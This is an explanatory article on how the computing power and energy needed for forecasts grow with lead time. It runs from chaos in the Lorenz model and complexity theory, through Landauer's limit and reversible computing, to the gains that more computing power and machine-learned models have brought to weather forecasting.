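However, a poor choice of method can still make the computation grow exponentially. The popular fourth-order Runge–Kutta method uses a fixed number of terms, so it can gain accuracy only by taking shorter steps. Cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 takes ten times as many steps, and the permitted error shrinks exponentially with lead time, so the number of steps grows exponentially too. Liao and Wang cite an estimate that reaching time 1,000 this way would take 3 × 10^160 years, whereas eight processors using the Taylor series reached it in under an hour and a half.

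The polynomial growth in computation is also a theorem. In 2016 Amaury Pouly and Daniel Graça proved that the computation needed to solve equations of this type, with a fixed number of variables, is at most a polynomial in the lead time, the number of correct digits wanted and the length of the path. The Lorenz model stays in a bounded region, so the length of its path grows only in proportion to *T*.

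No real fluid has a state defined to 4,000 digits. Liao and Wang calculated that even in a cube of air ten kilometres wide, heat makes the average temperature fluctuate randomly by about one part in 10^19. They ran the Lorenz model from starting points that differed by 10^-20, and the paths separated at about time 51. The 4,000-digit computation therefore reached roughly 200 times as far as a perfect measurement of real air would justify. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic is reliable to about time 35.

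### Skipping the steps

A forecaster can sometimes skip the intermediate steps. Compound interest is the simplest case, since a formula gives the balance after 50 years directly. The same is true of any linear rule, which multiplies the list of variables by a fixed table of numbers, called a matrix, at each step. Squaring the matrix gives a rule that jumps two steps, squaring again gives four, and so on. Forecasting a million steps ahead this way takes 25 matrix multiplications, and the number of multiplications grows only with the logarithm of the lead time. For *n* variables, each multiplication takes about *n*³ operations by the schoolbook method and about *n*^(9/4) by a method that Aaronson lists among OpenAI's October results.

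Some chaotic systems also have shortcuts. The tent map takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is below one half, or doubles its distance from 1 otherwise. Angelidis and colleagues use the fact that a change of variable turns this map into the logistic map, which has the same Lyapunov exponent. If the starting number is a fraction, every later number is a fraction with the same denominator (2/7 leads to 4/7, then 6/7, then 2/7 again), so a computer can work in whole numbers without rounding. Converting the result back to the logistic map adds an error of at most half a unit in the last digit, however many steps have passed.

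Repeated squaring works here too, because the numerator after *n* steps depends only on a remainder involving 2^*n*. If the denominator has a thousand digits, about 330 squarings give the state after 10^100 steps. So chaos alone doesn't make a forecast hard to compute. But the shortcut requires the starting value to be given as an exact fraction. A typical starting value has endless binary digits, and a forecast of *n* steps uses *n* of them, so just reading the input takes *n* operations.

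### When no shortcut is known

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running it step by step. His favourite example is Rule 30, one of 256 simple rules for colouring a row of squares black or white according to the row above. In Rule 30, a square is black if the square above-left is black and the squares above and above-right are both white, or if the square above-left is white and at least one of the other two is black. Running the rule from a single black square to row *n* takes about *n*² updates. Under Rule 90, by contrast, a few comparisons of binary digits give the colour of any square in any row from the same start.

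Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no such shortcut. If its centre column eventually repeated, a forecaster could divide *n* by the length of the cycle and use the remainder to look up the answer. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a hobbyist website, nobody had ruled out even this kind of repetition by October 2026.

Mathematicians have proved that no method can always work out what a computer program will do in its first *T* steps in far fewer than *T* steps. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. This argument, a form of the time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s, shows that some processes are irreducible, but it doesn't identify any process in nature as one of them.

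Results about particular systems usually need an extra assumption. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is "P-complete", meaning that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into a question about a Rule 110 pattern. If a large bank of processors could predict Rule 110 almost immediately, it could solve all of those problems almost immediately too. Most researchers think this is impossible, but that conjecture, known as P ≠ NC, is unproven. Even if it is true, it allows smaller savings, such as a method that takes *n*^1.5 updates instead of *n*².

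Akitoshi Kawamura proved in 2010 that some differential equations are "PSPACE-complete" to solve. Even over a fixed stretch of time, finding *n* correct digits of the solution can be as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the conjecture P ≠ PSPACE is true, this takes more than polynomial time. The result doesn't apply to the Lorenz equations because they are smooth enough for a Taylor series of any order.

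In 1990 Cristopher Moore proved, without relying on a conjecture, that a particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field can simulate any computer. It follows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the particle will *ever* enter a given region. This limits forecasting less than it may seem to, because a forecaster can still find where the particle will be at a stated time by simulating its motion until then.

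Quantum computers face a similar restriction. In 2007 Dominic Berry and colleagues proved that a general method for simulating a quantum system for a time *T* must query the system's description a number of times at least proportional to *T*. The proof assumes that the method can learn about the system only through these queries. Some quantum systems whose equations are written out have shortcuts. But Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov showed in 2017 that if all such systems had exponential shortcuts, quantum computers could solve every problem in PSPACE, which researchers consider very unlikely but have not ruled out.

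AI systems have settled several long-standing conjectures in complexity theory since October 2026, so these assumptions may soon be proved. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) still put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96% on 24 November, just after reading two proofs of its algebraic counterpart. A proof of P ≠ NP would also establish P ≠ PSPACE, but not P ≠ NC.

Proofs of hardness often have little bearing on practical forecasts, because they usually concern exact answers in the worst case. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. This is a standard example of an intractable problem, but people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible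 length.

### Where the cost rises steeply

Following one path through a system with many variables still takes fairly little computation. If every pair of *n* variables interacts, each step takes about *n*² operations. Tracking the probability of every combination of values takes far more, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, not with the lead time *T*. Twenty variables with ten possible values each have 10^20 combinations, and an exact description of 50 two-state quantum particles takes about 10^15 numbers. A longer forecast may bring in more variables, because influences have time to arrive from further away, but in three-dimensional space the number of variables grows at most as *T*³.

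Fluids differ from the Lorenz model because a more precise starting state requires more grid points as well as more digits. Halving the grid spacing in all three directions gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work rises 16-fold. If each halving adds two days to the forecast, ten more days take five halvings and about a million times the computation. Computation therefore grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, whereas in the Lorenz model the exponential growth in required precision adds only a few digits. Computation grows even faster in turbulent flows where each halving adds less time than the last.

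Uncertainty about the present can also increase the computation a forecast needs. If a forecaster knows all but 30 bits of the starting state, about a billion starting states are possible. Deciding whether any of them leads to a disaster resembles 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Until October 2026, most researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the worst-case running time of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The algorithm can also count the solutions, which corresponds to finding the exact share of starting states that end in disaster.

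Forecasters won't notice the difference soon. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do better.

Forecasters rarely need an exact share. They can estimate it by running the model from a random sample of starting states and counting how often the outcome occurs. If the outcome has probability *p*, the typical error of an estimate from *N* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is never more than 0.5/√*N*. With ten thousand runs, the typical error is therefore at most half a percentage point, however many possible starting states there are.

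Lead time doesn't appear in this formula or in the one for averages. If the temperatures in the runs have a standard deviation of 4°C, the mean of 100 runs has a typical sampling error of 0.4°C, whether the forecast is for ten days or ten years ahead. Halving that error takes four times as many runs at any lead time. However, a longer forecast makes each run longer, and it increases the spread between runs until the spread levels off at the system's normal variation.

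Rare outcomes need many more runs. To estimate a small probability *p* to within about 10% of its own value, a forecaster needs roughly 100/*p* runs, which is 10,000 for a one-in-a-hundred event and 100 million for a one-in-a-million event. If the outcome is a specific chain of events, each with a 50% chance, each additional event doubles the number of runs needed, so that number grows exponentially with lead time. Forecasters can often reduce it by steering runs towards the rare outcome and then correcting for the steering.

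A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the model or the arithmetic. Boekholt and colleagues found that crude simulations of three-body systems gave the right statistics, but this isn't true of all systems. On a computer with ordinary binary arithmetic, the tent map reaches exactly zero after about 50 steps and stays there, so every run in a large sample would give the same wrong answer. Angelidis and colleagues cite work on a related map in which the statistics remain distorted at any finite precision. Errors can change the outcome even without lasting chaos. The Lorenz model settles at one of two resting points when its constant of 28 is replaced with a smaller one. Liao and Wang describe a test of 29 standard methods in which the choice between those points seemed to depend at random on the size of the time step.

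### Training a model to look far ahead

All of this assumes the forecaster already knows the rules. A neural network has to learn them from examples, and whoever trains it must choose how many steps it predicts before its errors are scored. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues found that this choice involves a trade-off.

Researchers have proved that a network trained on long forecasts also does well on short ones, while one trained on short forecasts may fail at longer range. But long forecasts are harder to learn from. Training adjusts the network's settings in whatever direction reduces the error, so it can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. For a chaotic system, the number of peaks and dips in the error along a line between two sets of settings grows exponentially with the length of the training forecasts, which makes getting stuck more likely. For a system that repeats a cycle, the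 number grows only linearly.

In experiments on four simulated systems, the network's error first fell and then rose as the training forecasts got longer. The best length was usually neither a single step nor the lead time used in testing. On three larger datasets (simulated weather, measured sea surface temperatures and Amazon's share price), the best length was also more than one step.

The best length also increased with the computing time used for training, though the team tested this only in the food-web model. Finding the best length therefore takes a lot of computation, because a trial run with less computing time will make forecasts look best that are too short for the full training run. Starting with short forecasts and gradually lengthening them worked better than one-step training. It also worked better than the best fixed length for the repeating cycle, but not for the more chaotic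 systems.

The proof shows that the loss landscape gets rougher, but not that every training method must use exponentially more computation. Prior knowledge also helps a great deal. When the team started with the correct equations and had to find only a few constants, the roughness appeared only at much longer lead times. And training has to be done only once, since a network that has learned good rules can make any number of forecasts.

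## What is the least energy a forecast can use?

A longer forecast usually takes more arithmetic, and arithmetic on today's computers takes energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that physics sets a minimum energy only for operations that destroy information. The mathematician John von Neumann had reputedly thought that every elementary operation had such a minimum. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

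The reason is the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure a bit might be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. The computer has become more orderly, so its surroundings must become at least that much more disorderly, which they do by absorbing heat. Ordinary arithmetic routinely loses information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4. A computer that keeps only the 4 can't recover whether it added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

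Forecasts lose information in the same way. The logistic map turns both 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.64, so a computer that keeps only the latest number loses one bit about the past at every step. The least heat it can release therefore grows linearly with the length of the forecast, reaching 3 × 10^-18 joules after a thousand steps.

Real computers use far more energy than this limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts their energy use at about a billion times the limit. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) gave a figure of 10^-17 joules per bit operation, about 3,500 times the limit, and extrapolated that it would have to fall below *kT* within 20 years. The two figures probably measure different things, since a whole computer also uses energy to move data.

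### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased anything could use less energy than the Landauer limit. Landauer gave up on this idea because the records of old steps would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing information. The computer runs the calculation forwards, recording each step, and copies the answer. It then runs the calculation backwards, using each record to undo the step that produced it, until only the input and the answer remain.

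The backward run roughly doubles the computing time, and a full record needs memory in proportion to the number of steps. The computer can save memory by keeping a few intermediate states and clearing the records between them. According to Vitányi, a calculation that takes time *t* and memory *S* has a reversible version that takes time proportional to *t* and memory proportional to *S* × *t*^ε, for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.1, a calculation a thousand times longer needs about twice the memory, although a smaller ε means repeating more of the work. Methods that use even less memory take much longer. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes a compromise between earlier methods that needed exponential time and others that needed memory proportional to the square of the original.

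Vitányi also gives a formula for the heat that remains. The number of bits a computer must irreversibly supply or erase to turn *x* into *y* is about the length of the shortest program that computes *y* from *x*, plus the length of the shortest program that computes *x* from *y*. In a forecast, *x* is the present state and *y* is the predicted one. The first program is short because it contains only the rules and the lead time. The second must contain whatever information about the present can't be recovered from the prediction. So nearly all of this heat comes from erasing the starting data, and a forecaster who keeps the data can avoid most of it.

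A reversible computer also gives off heat by running at a finite speed. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that if the computer is in thermal contact with its surroundings, the least entropy it creates per operation is proportional to its speed. Running at half speed halves the heat per operation, but finishing on time then takes twice as many machines. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) describes the same trade-off for practical circuits.

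The advantage of reversible computing grows with the size of the machine. Heat has to leave through the surface, so an ordinary computer's speed can grow only with the square of its radius. Earley found that a reversible computer's speed can grow with the radius to the power 2.5. Making both machines a hundred times wider would therefore multiply the reversible computer's advantage by ten.

Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed a computer that would give off no heat, made of perfectly elastic billiard balls that compute by colliding. Each collision would magnify small errors in the balls' paths, much as in pinball. Bennett showed that even the faint gravity of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' motion within a hundred or so collisions.

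Engineers have built some reversible circuits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) mentions superconducting ones that gave off less energy than the Landauer limit at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, a far smaller reduction than a factor of a billion.

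### The cost of remembering what doesn't help

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) connected wasted energy directly to prediction. It covers any physical system, such as a molecule, in surroundings at temperature *T* and driven by an outside signal. In each step, the signal first changes, which does work on the system. The system then adjusts and exchanges heat with its surroundings. Its state depends on past values of the signal, so it acts as a memory.

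Two quantities describe how good this memory is. *I*_mem is how much information the system's state contains about the signal's current value, and *I*_pred is how much it contains about the next value. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia".

The argument then takes three steps:

1. When the signal changes, the system has not yet responded, so the work done equals the change in the system's average energy.
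2. The work that someone could still recover equals this energy change minus *kT* times the increase in uncertainty about the system's state, given the signal.
3. That increase is exactly *I*_mem − *I*_pred, because the system's state was related to the old signal and is now paired with the new one.

The wasted work at each change of the signal is therefore

*W* = *kT* (*I*_mem − *I*_pred),

with information measured in units of 1/ln 2 bits, so that one useless bit costs *kT* ln 2. The system usually wastes more energy as it adjusts, so over many steps the total is a lower bound.

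Suppose the signal is a coin that turns over with a 10% chance at each step, and the system stores a perfect copy of the current face. The copy holds one bit about the current face but only 0.53 bits about the next one. Storing the other 0.47 bits, which don't help predict the next face, uses about 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per step. The copy would require no energy if the coin never turned over, and the whole bit would be useless for prediction if the coin turned over half the time.

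The bound raises the minimum energy when a memory holds more useless information, but does not by itself raise it for longer lead times. In the tent map, for example, a memory that holds the first ten binary digits of the current number determines nine digits of the next one, and a memory that holds thirty determines twenty-nine. Both waste one bit per step, so the bound gives them the same minimum energy, although the larger memory can forecast twenty steps further.

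Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, derived similar bounds for any machine with a finite memory that handles a sequence piece by piece. Machines that generate a sequence, such as weather simulations, give off avoidable heat because they eventually have to clear stored information about the past that never shows up in their later output.

A generator can avoid this heat with a delay buffer. The generator computes a few steps ahead of its output and uses the held-back results to clear its memory reversibly. For the coin, a delay of one step reduces the avoidable heat to zero. For some other sequences, no finite delay is enough, but the avoidable heat approaches zero as the delay grows.

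Garner separately analyses a "forecaster", a machine that reads a sequence from outside and keeps everything in the sequence's past that bears on its future. If it reads one value at a time, the energy it wastes agrees with the formula of Still and colleagues. It can't use a delay buffer, because the next results have not happened yet. Simulating the coin can therefore waste no energy as heat, while tracking a real coin wastes the equivalent of 0.47 bits per step.

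### When wasting energy improves a forecast

Still and colleagues looked only one step ahead. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde, 2013) found that at longer lead times the best prediction can require wasting energy. The paper modelled a cell whose receptors bind a chemical whose concentration rises and falls in a regular cycle. The cell senses the chemical only through the number of occupied receptors.

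Receptors that respond instantly waste no heat, and they give the best forecasts for times up to about a fifth of a cycle ahead. Slower receptors do better beyond that. For forecasts three-eighths of a cycle ahead, the best response speed is close to the one that wastes the most heat. In an example with an average of ten occupied receptors, the formula gives about 4*kT* of wasted heat per cycle, which is about the least energy needed to erase six bits.

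Slow receptors help because the chemical passes through each intermediate level twice per cycle, once while rising and once while falling, so an instant reading gives the level but not the direction. A slower reading reflects the level an eighth of a cycle ago. Three-eighths of a cycle from now, half a cycle will have passed since that moment, and the level will be as far from its average as it was then, but on the opposite side. The reading can therefore contain more information about that future moment than about the present.

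Heat need not keep rising with lead time, because the signal repeats and the best response alternates between instant and slow as the lead time grows. The effect also requires a signal whose past contains information that its present value lacks. It disappeared when Becker and colleagues used a signal that switched at random without memory. A sensor that recorded the direction separately might predict well with less heat, but the model has only one reading.

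### The cost of learning the rule

Forecasters often have to learn the rules from data and then discard the data. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) calculates the Landauer limit for perhaps the simplest case, fitting a straight line through the origin. The computer starts with *n* pairs of numbers and ends with one number, the slope. The minimum energy is *kT* ln 2 times the difference, in bits, between the information in the data and the information in the slope.

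This energy grows almost linearly with the amount of data. At single precision, each pair contains about 52 bits when the signal and the noise are equally strong, so a million pairs require about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules. About 90% of that energy is due to the precision of the numbers, including digits that mostly record noise. Once the line is fitted, using it takes almost no energy, because multiplying by a known slope is nearly reversible, though rounding can make it irreversible.

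More data reduces the error in the slope but not the noise in the thing being predicted, so beyond some point collecting more isn't worth the energy. If the line is a trend over time, an error in the slope causes twice the forecast error at twice the lead time. Halving the slope error takes about four times the data, so for a fixed accuracy, the minimum energy for learning grows with the square of the lead time if the spacing and spread of the data stay the same.

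### An energy budget for one forecast

Forecasting the Lorenz system for 10,000 time units uses up about 13,000 bits of precision. Erasing that many bits takes about 4 × 10^-17 joules at the Landauer limit. Erasing Liao and Wang's starting state could take even less, because its numbers had at most two decimal places, followed by thousands of zeros.

An ordinary computer erases far more than this during the calculation. Suppose each of Liao and Wang's 1,200 processors performed ten billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and erased 64 bits each time. In 221 hours they would have erased about 6 × 10^20 bits, which would take about 2 joules at the limit. On hardware that uses a billion times the limit, the run would take about 500 kilowatt-hours. By these rough figures, intermediate results account for almost all of the energy, and a reversible computer could in principle avoid erasing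 them.

Measuring the starting state is a different problem, because a simple method needs higher-energy photons to be more accurate. Measuring an object's position to an accuracy of δ this way takes light with a wavelength of about δ. Each photon of that light has an energy of *hc*/δ, where *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light. That is 2 × 10^-15 joules per photon for an accuracy of one atom's width, and about 10^10 joules, as much energy as three tonnes of TNT, for an accuracy of the Planck length.

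By the Lyapunov formula, a forecast of length *T* with a tolerance of Δ needs δ = Δe^(−λ*T*). The photon energy is then

*E* ≈ (*hc*/Δ) e^(λ*T*),

which grows exponentially with lead time. Suppose that errors double daily and the forecaster will accept an error of one metre. A thirty-day forecast needs a photon of 2 × 10^-16 joules, a sixty-day forecast needs a billion times as much, and a hundred-day forecast needs about 250,000 joules. If the Lorenz variables were positions in metres, the forecast to time 10,000 would need a photon of about 10^3,910 joules. Converting the sun's entire mass to energy would yield only about 2 × 10^47.

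This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a proven minimum, and it depends on the measurement method. Averaging *N* photons of one wavelength reduces the error by a factor of √*N*, so halving the error takes four times the energy. The energy then grows as e^(2λ*T*), which doubles the exponent. Light doesn't always require the least energy, since an electron with a wavelength of one atom's width has about a hundredth of the energy of a photon with the same wavelength.

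The energy a photon must have is also different from the energy a measurement must waste. Physicists argued about this for decades using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and appears to extract work without expending any. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount that Léon Brillouin thought the demon must waste energy when it acquires information. In 1982 Bennett showed that acquiring and storing information can be reversible in principle, so the demon must waste energy only when it erases its memory. If so, the least *wasted* energy grows with the number of bits measured, and so only linearly with lead time. The forecaster would still need the full photon energy to begin with, and ordinary cameras absorb their photons without recovering that energy.

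### How fast matter can compute

Physics also limits the speed of computing. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs a time of at least *h*/(4*E*), where *h* is Planck's constant, to change into a state completely distinguishable from its current one. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short derivation, based on the fact that a quantum state is a combination of energy levels that oscillate at rates proportional to their energies. If the average energy is low, the levels take longer to move far enough out of phase to produce a distinguishable state.

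If each operation requires such a change, the number of operations per second is at most 4*E*/*h*. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd writes the same limit as 2*E*/πħ, where ħ is *h*/2π. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 operations per second, and the computer has to contain that joule but doesn't have to use it up. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers reach this limit if *E* counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out the operations.

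Treating a computer's whole mass as energy gives the most generous version of the limit. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It would perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits, and would look like matter at a billion degrees. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier used the uncertainty principle to derive a limit of *mc*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram, which is a quarter of the laptop's figure. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports that other physicists have largely disputed his derivation.

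The Margolus–Levitin theorem may not be enough to establish a limit on computing speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes theoretical systems whose ratio of computing speed to energy grows without limit as the computation gets longer. Jordan argues that establishing a speed limit also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

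Suppose, though, that a forecaster who can predict ten days ahead gets a budget 10^20 times as large. The table shows how far ahead they could then predict under four different laws for how the required budget grows with the length of the forecast.

| How the cost grows | Example | New lead time |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to lead time | Running a model at fixed precision | 10^21 days |
| As the fourth power of lead time | Computing the Lorenz system with enough digits | 1 million days (about 2,700 years) |
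| Doubles every day | Energy of a single measuring photon, if errors double daily | 76 days |
| Quadruples every day | Averaging photons, or a fluid model that gains two days per halving of its grid | 43 days |

The ultimate laptop would be a still larger improvement. A kilogram of today's computing hardware performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, and the physical limit is more than 10^35 times higher. Reaching that limit would extend the forecast by about four months if each extra day doubled the computation needed, and by about two months if each extra day quadrupled it.

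These gains would be much larger in a system where errors grow slowly. An error in the planets' positions takes about 11.5 million years to grow tenfold, so 10^20 times the photon energy would extend a forecast of their orbits by about 230 million years. In a turbulent flow with the −5/3 spectrum, no amount of energy could extend the forecast past the limit Lorenz described.

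## What has more computing power bought in weather forecasting?

Weather services have been buying faster computers since the 1950s and checking their forecasts against the weather that followed. In the US records, each extra day of forecast range has come with roughly 26 times the computing power. Since about 2022, machine-learned models have produced forecasts of similar quality with a small fraction of the computation, though they still rely on physics-based systems for their data.

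### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast begins with observations. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) lists more than 10,000 surface stations, 1,000 upper-air stations such as balloon sites, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped airliners and 30 weather satellites. These leave large gaps, so forecasters take a forecast made a few hours earlier and adjust it towards the new measurements, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate in each place. This step, called data assimilation, produces an analysis, which is their best estimate of the atmosphere's present state.

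A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each one. It uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate these values a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. According to Thompson and colleagues, running an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, can easily multiply the computation by 50 to 100.

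Halving the boxes in every direction takes 16 times the computation, and halving only their width takes eight times. Part of that increase comes from the shorter time steps that smaller boxes need. The calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance can cross more than about one box per step. ECMWF's boxes shrank from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By the eightfold rule, that change alone multiplied the computation by about 13,000. A common goal is a model with boxes 1 km wide, which Thompson and colleagues say would need 2,000 times as much computing power.

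### The price of one more day

The usual estimate is that weather forecasts have improved by about one day per decade. It comes from a 2015 review in *Nature* by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, and applies to forecasts for three to ten days ahead. At that rate, a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005.

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much computing power such gains required. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields (chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration) and fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. For weather, they compared NOAA's average error in predicting daily maximum and minimum temperatures with the total capacity of its computers. Three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017. Their fitted growth rate implies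 that NOAA's computing power increased more than a hundred-millionfold over the same years.

Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were about a third of a degree Fahrenheit (0.18°C) more accurate. The improvement was similar at other lead times, ranging from 0.30°F for seven-day forecasts to 0.36°F for six-day ones.

According to the fitted lines, forecasting one day further ahead with the same computers adds about 0.47°F to the error, for forecasts three to five days ahead. Removing that much error takes about 26 times the computing power. NOAA's capacity grew by 51% a year, so a 26-fold increase took about eight years, close to the figure of one day per decade. If the trend held, a thousand times the computing power would extend a forecast by about two days with the same accuracy, and a million times by about four.

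### Whether computing power caused the improvement

Thompson and colleagues say that computing power explains 73% to 94% of the variation in forecast error, depending on the lead time. They argue that this relationship is causal, for two main reasons. First, NOAA tests whether more computation helps before it buys more. For example, it can let a calculation with a one-hour limit run for two hours to simulate a computer twice as fast. Second, the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which they would be unlikely to have done if the extra computation were useless.

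NOAA's tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show that it accounts for a third of a degree per tenfold increase. NOAA's capacity grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in its logarithm, so anything else that improved steadily would fit the temperature record almost as well. Satellites, data assimilation and the models' treatment of clouds all improved over the same decades. Buyers' willingness to pay for computing power shows only that they believed it was worth the money.

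Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, are more cautious about a similar trend in climate models, where error fell by 13.5% with each doubling of computation. They call this the joint return on computation and scientific development, because the two can't be separated across generations of models. The weather result can be read the same way. Forecasts gained a day for each 26-fold increase in computing power, but other parts of forecasting were improving too, so computing power alone would probably have added less.

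### Forecasts from learned models

A machine-learned model forecasts with a neural network instead of solving the equations. Its developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather, adjusting its settings until it can predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast ten days ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting state. Each step covers as much time as many steps of a physics-based model.

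ECMWF (2025) put AIFS ENS, a machine-learning ensemble of 51 forecasts, into daily service on 1 July 2025. It runs more than ten times as fast as the centre's physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but its grid is coarser, at 31 km compared with the physics-based system's 9 km. ECMWF reported that AIFS ENS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature. ECMWF's detailed scorecard shows that its forecasts are worse high in the atmosphere, for example for temperatures at an altitude of about 16 km.

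Some comparisons favour physics-based forecasts over learned ones. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was substantially better than the learned system at every lead time examined when both sets of forecasts were left uncorrected. Forecasters usually correct a model's systematic errors statistically before publishing. After such a correction, the gap was much smaller and mostly significant only at short lead times.

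NOAA (2025) introduced learned models in December 2025, which it built by training GraphCast further on its own analyses. A single 16-day forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version, and the learned ensemble uses 9% of those of the physics-based ensemble. NOAA describes the learned ensemble's skill as comparable to the physics-based one's in one place, but says in another that it extends useful skill by 18 to 24 hours. If the second claim is right, the gain equals six to eight years of progress at the old rate. The single-forecast model predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the old system but their intensity worse. Combining both ensembles into one with 62 members gave the best results, so the physics-based forecasts still contain useful information that the learned ones lack.

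These models don't follow the relationship between computing power and forecast skill that Thompson and colleagues found, which was evidently specific to one method. By their fitted line, cutting the computation to 0.3% should have increased the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about 0.8°F, undoing about 14 years of progress. Instead, NOAA reports better forecasts of many large-scale features.

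### Training and borrowed data

The savings look smaller once training is included. NOAA's figures leave it out, as TechSpot reported. Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of the energy used per forecast for any of the weather systems they assessed, so they estimated it from running times and hardware. A five-day GraphCast forecast takes about 0.0011 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about seven minutes. The table shows their estimates of the energy used to train three models, and how much training adds to the energy used per forecast if a weather service makes four forecasts a day for a year.

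| Model | Training | Energy for training | Added to each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's 2022 model | 5.5 days on 1 chip | 37 kWh | 0.03 kWh |
| GraphCast | 4 weeks on 32 chips | 2,900 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Pangu-Weather | 4 networks, each 16 days on 192 chips | 62,000 kWh | 42 kWh |

Training accounts for more than 99% of each model's energy in that first year. For GraphCast, it adds about 1,800 times the energy of running the forecast. Developing physics-based models takes energy too, which is just as easy to leave out.

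Even so, *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that learned models consume between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over a year of use, including training. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) reports that training FourCastNet, an early learned model, took about as much energy as one conventional ten-day forecast with 50 ensemble members. It also notes that weather services may use the savings to run larger ensembles instead of reducing their energy use.

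The computing used to produce the data is harder to assign to any one model. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) says that learned models mostly depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based analyses for both training and forecasting. Colfescu and colleagues leave the energy used to produce ERA5 out of their estimates, and recommend dividing such shared energy use among everyone who uses the data. As long as weather services run physics-based models anyway, supplying the learned ones with starting states takes almost no extra computing. A service that abandoned its physics-based model would need another way to carry out data assimilation.

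### Estimates of the atmosphere's limit

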